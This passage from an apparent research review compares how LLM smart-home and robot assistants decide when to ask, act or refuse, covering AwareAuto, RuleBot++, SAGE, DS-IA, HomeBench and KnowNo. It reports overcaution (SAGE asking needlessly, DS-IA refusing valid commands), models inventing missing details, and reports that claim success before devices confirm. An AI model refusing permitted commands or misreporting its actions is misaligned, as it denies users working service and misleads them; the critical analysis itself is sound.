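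Thirteen people aged 23 to 34, recruited through the researchers' social circles, tested the menus in a fictional home. Six of them were master's or doctoral students in computing. They went through a fixed list of 21 ambiguous commands, such as "Make the bedroom atmosphere lively", and for each one the researchers randomly assigned text or pictures. Participants rated the results from 1 to 5:

| | Text | Pictures |
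|---|---|---|
| Overall effectiveness | 4.04 | 3.69 |
| Match with what the participant meant | 3.88 | 3.92 |

Text was slightly more effective, and the two forms matched people's intentions almost equally well. Calò and De Russis report no significance test for these differences and conclude that neither form was consistently better.

The interviews help to explain why. Some participants found pictures easier to understand and better at conveying an atmosphere. Others preferred text for its detail, or because one picture might not show enough when several devices have to change. One suggested printing numbers such as the temperature on the pictures. Two wanted to choose more than one option, and another wanted to answer by voice when away from the device. The menu didn't suit one participant at all, because he doesn't listen to music when he relaxes.

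Users can also choose an attractive picture that the home cannot reproduce, a problem the ratings don't reflect. The fictional home has only one lamp, in the kitchen, yet one participant praised a picture for its soft light beside the bed. At least six of the 21 commands need something the home lacks: four concern bedroom lighting, one concerns the living room and one the garage door. The prompt for text options limits them to the home's devices and their properties, but the prompt for pictures has no such limit. Sasha's relevance check would be useful before the system draws anything.

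The experiment shows that people can use such menus and mostly like them. It had no condition in which the system acted on its best guess, so it does not show whether the result is worth the interruption.

### A complete rule to check

A system can also make its best guess and show the user the finished plan, as IoTGPT can. This suits automations in particular, because they run later, perhaps when nobody is watching. For a request to make the living room cozy in the evening, the three approaches could look like this:

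| What the user sees | Example | What the user has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "What would make it cozy for you?" | Put the wish into words | The model misunderstands the answer |
| Menu | Dim light, a warmer room or soft music | Pick an option | No option fits, or the home cannot produce it |
| Complete rule | "When I get home after 6 p.m., set the lamp to 40 and the heating to 21°C" | Check every part | The user overlooks a mistake, or the stored commands differ from the text |

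Showing users a complete rule gives them the most information, but it also makes it easiest for them to approve without thinking. They can say "yes" to a rule without reading it, whereas answering an open question requires them to say something about what they want.

*Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AwareAuto, which takes this approach and creates rules from speech, gestures and the user's position. A user can point at a ceiling light and ask for it to come on at this time every day. A language model first writes the rule in plain language, with the light and the time filled in, and AwareAuto shows it to the user, who can edit the text or describe a change. The model then translates the rule into instructions for the devices. If this fails, AwareAuto explains why so that the user can change the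 rule.

On 205 recorded examples of people describing complex rules, AwareAuto produced a correct rule 91.7% of the time and failed on 17. An attentive reader could spot some of the mistakes. When a user wanted the curtains closed for a midday nap on the sofa, the model left out "at noon", so the curtains would close whenever the user slept there. Other mistakes arose when the model translated the rule into device instructions. In one, it replaced clapping with snapping fingers as the signal for a rule, which a user who checked only the plain-language version would not have noticed.

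Shi and colleagues also had ten people create five complex rules each in a virtual living room with 18 devices. AwareAuto got 38 of the 50 rules right without correction, and users completed the rest within five rounds. If the logic was badly wrong, users tended to describe the whole rule again. For a smaller mistake, they named the part to change. They edited the text by hand only after two failed attempts. Users also adapted to the system. After AwareAuto misidentified a device a user had pointed at, the user named devices aloud from then on.

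This is good evidence that people can correct a rule once they know it is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that they notice mistakes unprompted, because the researchers explained the intended rule and required every participant to end up with a correct one. At home, nobody makes users try again after they approve a rule that lacks "at noon".

### Approving the wrong rule

Gallo, Paternò and Malizia (2024) provide more direct evidence in *A conversational agent for creating automations exploiting large language models*. They connected a chatbot called RuleBot++ to Home Assistant and let participants save rules that contained mistakes. RuleBot++ uses GPT-4 to discuss the rule with the user and write the code. Separate software then checks that the code has the right format and refers only to devices in the home. GPT-4 repairs formatting errors without telling the user, but the chatbot reports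 missing devices and suggests alternatives. It then summarises the rule in plain language and asks for confirmation before saving it.

Sixteen people aged 26 to 60 created three rules and modified one, using both RuleBot++ and Home Assistant's own on-screen form. The saved rules contained 19 errors with the chatbot and 17 with the form. Most of the errors with the form came from one confusing control for joining two conditions with "or". The chatbot's errors were more varied:

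| Source of the error | Number | Could the summary reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user described the rule wrongly | 3 | Only if the user noticed their own mistake |
| The chatbot misread ambiguous wording | 3 | Yes, the summary described the wrong rule accurately |
| The model wrote code that did not match the request | 13 | No, the mistake was only in the hidden code |

In one example of misread wording, Participant 7 wanted the coffee machine to start when they got out of bed, provided that it was between 7 and 7.30 on a working day. RuleBot++ instead made the working day the trigger and getting out of bed a condition to check. Its summary described this faulty rule correctly, and the participant confirmed it. The difference between "when" and "if" is easy to miss in a sentence that mentions all the right details, but it can stop the coffee machine from ever starting.

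Even a perfectly attentive user would have missed the most common mistake, because the summary matched the request. Participants wanted an air purifier to start only if someone was in the bedroom, where the person in the scenario also had a desk. In nine of the 16 cases, the code used the bed sensor instead of the room sensor, so the purifier would stay off while the person worked at the desk. The automatic check also missed the error because the bed sensor exists.

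More confirmations would not solve this problem, because the user would be approving a description that doesn't match the code. Gallo and colleagues suggest adding a representation that ordinary software produces directly from the code, without the language model. The user would then see "bed sensor" and have a chance to object. AwareAuto would benefit from the same change, since it shows the user the rule before translating it, and the translation can introduce new mistakes.

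Confirmations helped at least once, according to participant 13, who said that a request had revealed a mistake in progress. But Gallo and colleagues counted only the errors left in saved rules, so their results cannot show what share of visible mistakes people caught. Some participants appreciated the control that confirmations gave them, but two complained of too many requests, including participant 7, who had confirmed the faulty coffee rule.

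Participants strongly preferred the chatbot even though it was no more accurate. Its average usability score was 89.8 out of 100, against 62.9 for the form. The most complex rule took an average of 4.6 minutes with the chatbot and 8 with the form. But one participant felt unsure what the chatbot was doing, a worry that seems reasonable given the hidden sensor errors.

### What studies of explanations measure

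Recent studies of explanations still rely heavily on ratings like these, which do not show whether anyone found a mistake. Gallo, Maenza and colleagues (2025), in *Context-dependent Explainable Daily Automations*, tested explanations of conflicts between rules. For example, one rule may open the windows when the air is bad, which cools the room until another rule turns on the heating. Twenty-five students used a chatbot and a visual dashboard to deal with three such problems each. They rated the chatbot 4.4 out of 5 for ease of detecting problems and the dashboard 3.04.

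That rating measures how easy detection felt. Both tools listed the problems the software had already found, and the study does not report how many each student identified or solved correctly. Sixteen students complained that they could not tell from the dashboard whether they had fixed anything. The researchers plan to test quantitatively whether the tools help people find and solve problems.

Other studies have concentrated on security. *SecureTAP* (Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò, 2025) tested an assistant for writing rules that also deals with security and privacy risks. The study of 15 people examined how well the assistant addressed those risks and whether participants trusted its advice, and found that it made people more aware of possible problems. An experiment by Martone, Cena and colleagues came closer to measuring what people do. It compared types of security warning and found that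 detailed, informal explanations were better liked and more effective in promoting safe automation. But users reading an ordinary summary don't have a warning to point out the danger, so they have to notice the wrong sensor or the missing "at noon" themselves.

Larger samples do not solve this problem if the measure stays the same. *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems* reports that 118 participants viewed generated explanations positively and accepted them readily. Ready acceptance could even be a drawback if a system sometimes describes its own rules wrongly. A more useful experiment would put known mistakes into some proposals and count how many flawed proposals and how many correct ones people reject. It would also have to run for several weeks, because people may read their first confirmation far more carefully than their fiftieth.

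## SAGE and DS-IA: asking too often and too rarely

RuleBot++ asks for confirmation at a fixed point, just before it saves a rule. Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, instead let the language model decide at every step whether to ask the user something, and found that it could ask too often. Jin, Ni and colleagues (March 2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, responded with DS-IA (Dual-Stage Intent-Aware), which examines the whole request before writing any commands. In their tests, DS-IA needed the user less often than SAGE and refused far more impossible requests than a plain prompt did, but it also got more ordinary commands wrong.

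### A question as one tool among many

SAGE gives the model a set of tools, which are programs that each do one job, such as looking up the user's preferences, searching the TV schedule, controlling devices or asking the user a question. At each step, the model receives the request, the list of tools and a record of its steps so far. It writes its reasoning, names a tool and supplies the input. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again, until the model ends the process.

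Rivkin and colleagues demonstrated the loop on real devices with the request "Put the game on by the dresser". The model first tried the preference tool, which had nothing relevant, so it asked the user about their sports preferences, and the loop paused until the user answered aloud. The model then found the right channel in the schedule, worked out which television was by the dresser, turned it on and changed the channel. The question was worth asking because the home's data didn't contain the answer.

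But Rivkin and colleagues report that adding the question tool can also make SAGE "over-cautious", so that it asks the user before trying other sources. Under the expected-cost rule, every question has a cost, c. SAGE's loop assigns no such cost, so asking the user is just another way to get information. The researchers worded the prompt to discourage needless questions, and they describe finding the right balance as an open research problem. They don't report how often SAGE asked.

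Rivkin and colleagues' main test couldn't show this either, because they switched off the question tool so that the 50 tasks could run automatically. With GPT-4, SAGE completed 75% of the tasks, or 76% in the later version of the paper, *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*. Six of the nine GPT-4 failures they analysed came from misunderstanding a vague command, and a question might have helped in those cases.

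Other models ask too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which models tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them. Giving a model a way to ask therefore doesn't determine how often it will ask.

### Sorting the request, then checking each command

DS-IA begins with a snapshot of the home that lists the rooms, their devices and each device's current state. In the first stage, a language model checks each operation in the request against this snapshot. It judges whether the room exists, whether the device is there and whether the device can do what the user wants, and it gives a reason. It then labels the whole request valid, invalid or mixed. If nothing in the request is possible, DS-IA refuses without writing any commands.

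Otherwise, the request goes to the second stage along with the reasons. The model writes the device commands, and ordinary software looks up each command's room, device and capability, in that order. If any lookup fails, the software replaces the command with an error marker. Both stages check these three facts, but the model checks them against the user's sentence and the software against the command.

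Jin and colleagues work through a request with three parts: switching on the reading lamp in the bedroom, setting a dehumidifier in the kitchen to 50%, and locking the front door. The home has a reading lamp in the bedroom, which is off, and an unlocked smart lock at the entrance. The kitchen has an oven and a fridge but no dehumidifier. The first stage sorts the request as mixed, and the second checks the three commands:

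| Command | Room | Device | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the bedroom reading lamp | Found | Found | Supported | Runs |
| Set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% | Found | Missing | None to check | Error marker |
| Lock the front door | Found | Found | Supported | Runs |

The software's three checks don't cover values. "Set the balcony light to 150" would pass, because the balcony, the light and its brightness operation all exist. DS-IA would still need a schema check like Home Assistant's to catch it.

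### Doing two things out of three

DS-IA turns on the lamp, locks the door and tells the user: "Executed lamps and locks. Failed: Kitchen dehumidifier not found." This is better than refusing the whole request, since someone going to bed wants the door locked whether or not the kitchen has a dehumidifier. Jin and colleagues argue that a loop like SAGE's might keep searching for the dehumidifier and fail to lock the door. In DS-IA, an error marker takes the failed command's place in the list, so the later commands stay in order.

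Partial execution is riskier when the parts of a request depend on each other. Suppose someone says "turn off the central heating and turn on the bedroom heater", but the home has no bedroom heater that the system can control. DS-IA would turn off the heating and report the missing heater, which the user might not notice if they are half asleep. Because it checks each command separately, it does not detect that the user wanted both or neither. Asking the user before running the first command would avoid leaving them without heat.

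The report is also too vague to reveal a wrong command. "Executed lamps and locks" doesn't identify which lamp came on, and the user would hear the same words if the model had unlocked the door by mistake. In the published algorithm, the software composes this message from the results of its checks without waiting for the devices to respond. If the bolt jammed, the user could still hear that the lock command had succeeded. A more useful report would be "The bedroom reading lamp is on and the front door is locked", given only after both devices had confirmed it.

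### Inferring the lamp from its state

A system can sometimes use device states to resolve an ambiguous request instead of asking the user. Suppose a bedroom has two lamps, with lamp A on and lamp B off, and somebody says "turn on the lamp". The request is ambiguous from the device names alone, but lamp A is already on, so the user probably means lamp B. Jin and colleagues expect the system to turn on lamp B without asking. If both lamps are off, they expect it to ask which one.

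SAGE already did something similar. According to the later version of Rivkin and colleagues' paper, SAGE's prompts can help it choose a device partly by considering which one is currently on. DS-IA does this before planning, when the model has information about the whole home.

The inference relies on an accurate snapshot, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. If someone has cut the power to lamp A at the wall, the snapshot may still list it as on. When the user sees that lamp A is dark and asks for light, the system instead turns on lamp B, which is beside a sleeping partner.

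Even with an accurate snapshot, a system can choose the wrong device if the user is mistaken about the home. Suppose a house has two smart locks, and the front door is already unlocked while the back door is locked. A resident who believes both are locked says "unlock the door" to let in a visitor at the front. Only the back door can change state, so the system unlocks it. The visitor gets in anyway, nobody notices the mistake, and the back door may stay unlocked all night. Choosing the only device that can change state spares the user a question about a lamp, but it creates a security problem with locks, so a system should ask before choosing a door this way.

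It is also unclear what makes DS-IA ask the user a question. Its first stage has no category for ambiguous requests, and neither the published algorithm nor the prompts contain a step for asking one. Unlike the robotics system KnowNo, DS-IA does not set a confidence threshold.

*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes an assistant designed for small models that run inside the home. It sorts commands into three types. "Turn on bedroom light" is direct, "the room is too hot" is indirect because the system can work out a response from the devices, and "I want to relax" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the person. The assistant asks the user to confirm its plan only when a command is ambiguous. Lim and colleagues present this as a safeguard for sensitive operations such as unlocking doors, but "unlock the front door" is a direct command and would run without confirmation, even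 if speech recognition had mistaken "lock" for "unlock".

AdaHome uses the answers to avoid repeating questions. It estimates the probability that a device should be on from similar past requests, giving more weight to recent ones. For identical requests, the weight falls by about half in a week. If the user had the lamp on while relaxing yesterday (weight 0.905) but off a week ago (weight 0.497), the estimate is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.497), or about 0.65. Because the estimate combines past requests, one unusual evening doesn't outweigh an established habit. The method covers only on and off, so it cannot learn how bright the lamp should be.

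### The 50 tasks with questions allowed

Jin and colleagues reran SAGE on its 50 tasks with its question tool switched on and compared it with DS-IA. A system succeeded on a clear task if it took the right action without asking, and on an ambiguous task if it stopped and asked for the missing information.

| | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks: correct action without asking | 42.86% | 71.43% |
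| Ambiguous tasks: correct question | 75.00% | 75.00% |

If the results hold up, DS-IA needed the user less often and was no worse at identifying when it did. A system that simply asked less would probably have done worse on the ambiguous tasks.

The paper doesn't report how many tasks were clear and how many were ambiguous. If each task ran once and belonged to one of the two groups, only two splits fit the percentages: 42 clear tasks and 8 ambiguous ones, or 14 and 36. The first is more likely, because Rivkin and colleagues wrote the tasks for a system that couldn't ask questions. In that case, correct actions rose from 18 to 30 out of 42, a substantial gain. But the unchanged 75% would be 6 correct questions out of 8, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 62.5%.

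SAGE failed 57.14% of the clear tasks, but this doesn't establish Jin and colleagues' conclusion that it asked the user redundant questions in over half of them. A wrong command or an unreadable output also counts as a failure, and the researchers themselves blame such errors for some of SAGE's poor results. Its over-ask rate could therefore be much lower than 57%. Similarly, the 25% failure rate on ambiguous tasks is only an upper limit on each system's under-ask rate, since a system might have failed by asking the wrong question.

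In the breakdown by type of task, SAGE and DS-IA cannot have been tested on the same number of tasks that involve identifying the right device, and the paper doesn't explain why. SAGE scored 46.15% on these tasks and DS-IA scored 69.44%. With so few tasks, the first score must come from 6 out of 13 or an equivalent fraction, and the second from 25 out of 36 or an equivalent fraction. The discrepancy matters because the ability to infer the right device from its state should reduce needless questions.

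Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Jin and colleagues say they chose it to match the original SAGE experiments, but it isn't among the five models that Rivkin and colleagues tested. The choice probably hurt SAGE, whose designers had tuned its prompts for GPT-4. Counting only tasks that failed in all three runs, they found 9 failures in 150 attempts with GPT-4 and 96 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison therefore shows that DS-IA performs better on a weak model, but not how the two systems would compare on a strong one.

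### More refusals, fewer correct commands

To test impossible requests, Jin and colleagues used HomeBench (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which mixes valid and invalid commands for simulated homes. They ran SAGE and DS-IA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, and compared them with the same model given only a prompt and a few worked examples. That prompt already tells the model to write "error_input" when a device or function doesn't exist.

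The table shows the share of requests that each system handled exactly right. The last column adds a result from Li, Guo and colleagues for o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that was also given only a prompt and examples.

| Request | Qwen, prompt only | Qwen with SAGE | Qwen with DS-IA | o3-mini, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 66.96% | 48.63% | 50.40% | 83.77% |
| Invalid, one device | 14.07% | 29.84% | 87.04% | 88.36% |
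| Valid, several devices | 37.55% | 9.09% | 50.00% | 57.51% |
| Mixed, several devices | 0.49% | 1.77% | 24.49% | 38.49% |

DS-IA correctly refused about six times as many invalid single commands as the prompt alone. But its accuracy on valid single commands was 16.56 percentage points lower, a loss of about a quarter of the successes. Jin and colleagues call this a "slight recall loss", but that understates the problem, since DS-IA failed on about half of these commands, the simplest a household would give.

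Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people ask for impossible things. In HomeBench, slightly more than half of the single commands are invalid. In the manufacturers' logs that Men and colleagues studied, only about one utterance in twenty belonged in a "reject" category. If 50 out of 1,000 single commands were invalid, DS-IA would correctly refuse about 36 more of them than the prompt alone, but fail on about 157 more valid ones. It would then be worthwhile only if acting on an impossible request were more than four times as bad as failing on a possible one. That could be true of a garage door, which HomeBench includes, but hardly of a lamp. HomeBench has no door locks, so we can infer little from these results about the front door in the worked example.

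HomeBench also gives no credit for asking. One command is for a dehumidifier in the store room, which doesn't have one. SAGE adjusted the one in the study room instead, while DS-IA refused, which HomeBench counts as correct. In a real home, the person may have named the wrong room, and asking "Did you mean the study?" would be more helpful than either response.

The mixed requests, which average about six operations each, test partial execution. DS-IA got every operation right in 24.49% of them. An 80% chance of getting each operation right would give a similar result, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. Although most individual operations succeed, about three in four of these requests contain at least one mistake, so an accurate report of what happened is essential.

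Jin and colleagues report an overall HomeBench score of 1.77% for SAGE and 58.56% for DS-IA. The SAGE figure is almost certainly an error. It is identical to SAGE's score on mixed requests and doesn't fit its scores of 48.63% and 29.84% on single commands. Weighting SAGE's score in each category by the category's size gives about 29.5%, close to the 29.98% for the prompt alone. Jin and colleagues argue that SAGE scores low because it has no way to stop early and keeps searching for devices that don't exist, but SAGE refused twice as many invalid single commands as the prompt alone did.

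SAGE was built for vague requests and long-running tasks, whereas HomeBench rewards exact answers to explicit commands. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested newer models on HomeBench's mixed requests, with and without the kind of loop SAGE uses. They found that the loop added little to multi-device control but showed promise for responding to failures, such as devices going offline.

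### What the first stage adds

The first stage, which Jin and colleagues call a "semantic firewall", does not seem to be the main cause of the rise in correct refusals from 14.07% to 87.04%, although they credit it with the rise. When they removed this stage in a test on 1,000 HomeBench tasks, the system still refused 83.29% of invalid single commands, compared with 88.69% for the complete system.

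The first stage therefore added only 5.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement probably came from the software lookup in the second stage. If the model writes a command for a missing dehumidifier, the lookup fails and the error marker counts as a correct refusal, even if the model didn't detect that the device is missing. An experiment without the lookup would show whether this is right, but the paper doesn't include one.

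The number of requests that the first stage stopped supports the same conclusion. It passed 819 of the 1,000 tasks to the second stage, so it refused at most 181. Jin and colleagues say that 38.6% of HomeBench's instructions are invalid. If the same share of these tasks was invalid, the first stage caught fewer than half of the invalid ones, even if it never refused a valid request.

Still, the lookup cannot entirely replace the first stage, which compares the user's sentence with the home. SAGE's command for the study room would pass all three of the lookup's checks, and only the first stage could catch it. The extra 5.4 points may consist largely of such cases. They matter beyond their number because a command that reaches the wrong device has a physical effect, while a command for a missing device has none.

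The fall in accuracy on valid commands is harder to explain. The lookup probably didn't cause it, because a correct command passes as long as the snapshot is accurate. The first stage may have refused some valid requests, or its reasons may have misled the model when it wrote the commands. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o made this kind of mistake when it refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. But the ablation results don't include accuracy on valid commands, so they can't show whether removing the first stage would have reversed the fall.

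The first stage also nearly doubled the text the model processed, from 2.98 million to 5.82 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Jin and colleagues reply that reading a prompt takes much less computation than writing commands, and that the first stage saves writing. But the second stage used only about 3,000 tokens per request, roughly the length of HomeBench's prompt, so most of what the first stage saved was also reading.

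The lookup is easy to recommend for a household that wants to run a small model at home, since it needs no language model and blocks only commands that couldn't have worked. The first stage is worth adding only if its benefits outweigh the extra processing and, possibly, some refused valid requests. A stronger model may avoid this trade-off. With only a prompt and a few examples, o3-mini refused slightly more invalid single commands than DS-IA and was right on 83.77% of the valid ones.

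## KnowNo: a statistical rule for when a robot asks

SAGE and DS-IA leave the decision to ask largely to the language model, so a household can't choose in advance how often the system may go wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that lets the user set the acceptable error rate. KnowNo plans the actions of robots that move objects on a table or in a kitchen. It lists several possible actions, drops the unlikely ones, and asks a person unless exactly one is left. It uses past cases with known answers to determine which actions count as unlikely.

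### From a request to a list of options

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo gives a language model a prompt containing the objects in view, the request and a few worked examples. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the model which option is right and records the probability the model gives each letter.

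Scoring single letters avoids a bias against longer descriptions. A sentence's probability shrinks with every word, so a long description of the right action could score lower than a short description of a wrong one.

Letter probabilities can still be poorly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff based on how the model performed on past cases.

### A cutoff from 19 cases

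Someone first collects calibration cases, which are requests with the right action labelled. For each case, the software calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right action. A low score means that the model favoured the right action, and a high one means that it nearly ruled it out. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k, where

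k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

Here N is the number of calibration cases and ε is the share of errors the user will accept. With N = 19 and ε = 0.2, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the 16th smallest score is 0.7, the software keeps every action with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

The table applies this cutoff to two requests in a home with three lamps.

| | "Turn on the lamp" | "Turn on the lamp, I want to read" |
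|---|---|---|
| Reading lamp | 0.48, kept | 0.85, kept |
| Desk lamp | 0.41, kept | 0.10, dropped |
| Hall lamp | 0.11, dropped | 0.05, dropped |
| Result | Ask which lamp | Turn on the reading lamp |

The method treats each new request as a twentieth case of the same kind as the other 19. If the twenty cases come in random order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to twentieth. It therefore has at least a 16 in 20 chance of falling at or below the cutoff, which keeps the right action in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

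Allowing fewer errors makes the robot ask more questions. With a 10% allowance, the cutoff moves to the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, every action with a probability of at least 0.08 stays, and the robot also asks about the lamp for reading.

With a 1% allowance, the formula gives the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), which covers robots that follow route instructions, sets out the standard rule for this case. The rule keeps every option, so the robot always asks. A 1% allowance needs at least 99 calibration cases. A household that gives two lock commands a day would need about fifty days to collect that many for its locks alone.

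### What the 80% covers

In the example, the set of remaining actions includes the right one in at least 80% of new cases. Ren and colleagues extend this guarantee to finished tasks by assuming that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The robot then fails only when the right action is missing from the set.

The 80% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give lower coverage. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, about one in ten sets of 19 cases would give coverage below 68%. They use 400 cases and tighten the cutoff until they can be 99% confident that their particular set gives the rate the user requested. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

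The 80% is also an average over all requests. If locks make up a fifth of requests, the rule could miss the right action for every lock request and still meet its target. The actions a robot takes without asking can also be right less than 80% of the time. If it asks about 50 of 100 requests and all 20 misses fall among the other 50, it is wrong 40% of the time when it acts without asking. KnowNo's guarantee counts every miss equally, whereas the expected-cost rule would give a miss on a lock more weight than a miss on a lamp.

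The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a plan, so KnowNo scores each calibration plan by its worst step. This makes the 80% apply to the whole plan.

### When the home changes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Changes in a home can easily break this assumption. If a household labels its cases in July, "make the bedroom comfortable" probably refers to the air conditioner, but in January it refers to the heating. Adding a second lamp makes "the living room light" ambiguous. A grandparent who moves in may call the thermostat "the boiler". The cutoff stays the same after each change, and nothing warns the household that the 80% guarantee may no longer hold.

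Feliren and colleagues measured the effect of moving to new buildings. When they drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Whole-route coverage was lower when they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others. *ENCP* still met its targets for the average step in the new buildings, but a robot that gets most steps right can still end up in the wrong room.

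*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports coverage below a 90% target in nearly all cases, even with a variant of the method designed to tolerate limited change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports that hardware wear and sensor drift can have the same effect, and recommends recalibrating systems in long-term use. Recalibrating in a home would mean asking residents to label new cases after every significant change, and the robot's rate of questions doesn't include that work.

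### Tests on a table and in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that rearranged coloured blocks and bowls. The requests were vague about the object, the number of objects or the position. Of the methods compared, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, with 200 trials per setting. The main baseline, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches the target. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set, with the largest savings on the most ambiguous requests.

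The researchers then tested KnowNo on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so the comparison is mainly about how many questions each method asks.

| | Correct plan | Completed task | Asked for help |
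|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Human help made a large difference, and KnowNo used less of it than Simple Set. But KnowNo still asked at least one question in 92% of the toy-food trials. The researchers had made many requests ambiguous on purpose, so an ordinary home should need fewer questions, though these results don't show how many fewer.

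The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. The difference comes from physical failures, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also assumed that people always gave the right answer, so a tired resident who picks the metal bowl would lower the success rate further.

When the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced the kitchen robot's model, in a test that did not run the plans on the robot, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E regardless of content, and the calibration compensated by keeping more options. A household with a weaker model would get about the same accuracy but have to answer many more questions.

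### Always asking or never asking

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo in *AmbiK*, and it did much worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail. For example, one task asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other in "a mug", when the kitchen has both a ceramic and a glass one. They tested KnowNo and two related methods on four models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The methods typically asked about every task or none. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" was simpler and, in most cases, more accurate.

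An overconfident model can make the robot ask too rarely or too often. Suppose a model always gives its top option a probability of 99% and is right 85% of the time. With an error allowance of 20%, the cutoff comes from a case the model got right, so only the top option passes and the robot never asks. With an allowance of 10%, the cutoff comes from a case the model got wrong, where the right action had a probability of less than 1%. Other options that unlikely can then pass too, and the robot asks about most requests. The guarantee holds either way, but the questions don't help identify doubtful requests.

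Ivanova and colleagues also repeated KnowNo's kitchen experiment with its original tasks. They got 79% success and an 80% help rate, similar to Ren and colleagues' results. This suggests that the poor results on *AmbiK* come from its longer and more varied tasks rather than from a mistake in reimplementing the method.

### Fewer questions and a third option

Training the model with the cutoff in mind can reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, penalised a small model during training whenever a wrong action passed the cutoff alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and the added penalty reduced it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from teaching the model the task. Coverage stayed above the target, at 98.1%, in 80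 missions with new objects and a new layout. This is encouraging for a home that acquires new devices, although the trained model had exceeded its target by a similar margin before the objects and layout changed.

Another approach gives up the guarantee and weighs the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant this way. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

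Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, kept the conformal set but objected to KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes each result in words and adds the option "none of the above". If only one movement passes the cutoff, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a clarifying question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

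This separates not knowing what the user wants from not being able to do it. When a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the robot can find out which hole they mean by asking which hand is dominant. If the robot can't fit the block into either hole, the user's answer won't help.

When the task was to place a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps. The rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a clarifying question as a single step because answering it takes less effort than steering the arm. That count probably understates the interruption for someone in another room.

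More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the number of questions. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before giving its probabilities, it often treated almost everything as ambiguous and asked nearly every time. Results were better when the model first listed what the user might mean and how likely each meaning was.

### Confidence and the state of the home

In their comparison of earlier systems, Jin and colleagues sum up KnowNo's main limitation as "Linguistic confidence ≠ Physical truth". A model may assign 95% confidence to a command for a kitchen dehumidifier because the sentence sounds reasonable, even though the kitchen has no dehumidifier. Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA only against SAGE and a plain prompt, so their results don't show how often KnowNo would make this mistake.

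But KnowNo can consider physical conditions as well as wording. Its input already includes a list of objects, and a smart home could add the state of every device, so the model could favour a lamp that is off, as DS-IA is meant to do. The calibration labels also reflect physical facts, because a confident command for a missing device counts as an error and moves the cutoff. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the earlier robot planner SayCan preferred an action only if it suited the request and was likely to succeed in the robot's current surroundings.

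In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked six models that read text and images why a simulated robot had dropped an object. From camera images alone, no model did better than always guessing the most common cause, and the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. When the researchers added the robot's force measurements as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than that guess. Physical data can therefore improve a model's answers, but the model's confidence still needs checking against known cases.

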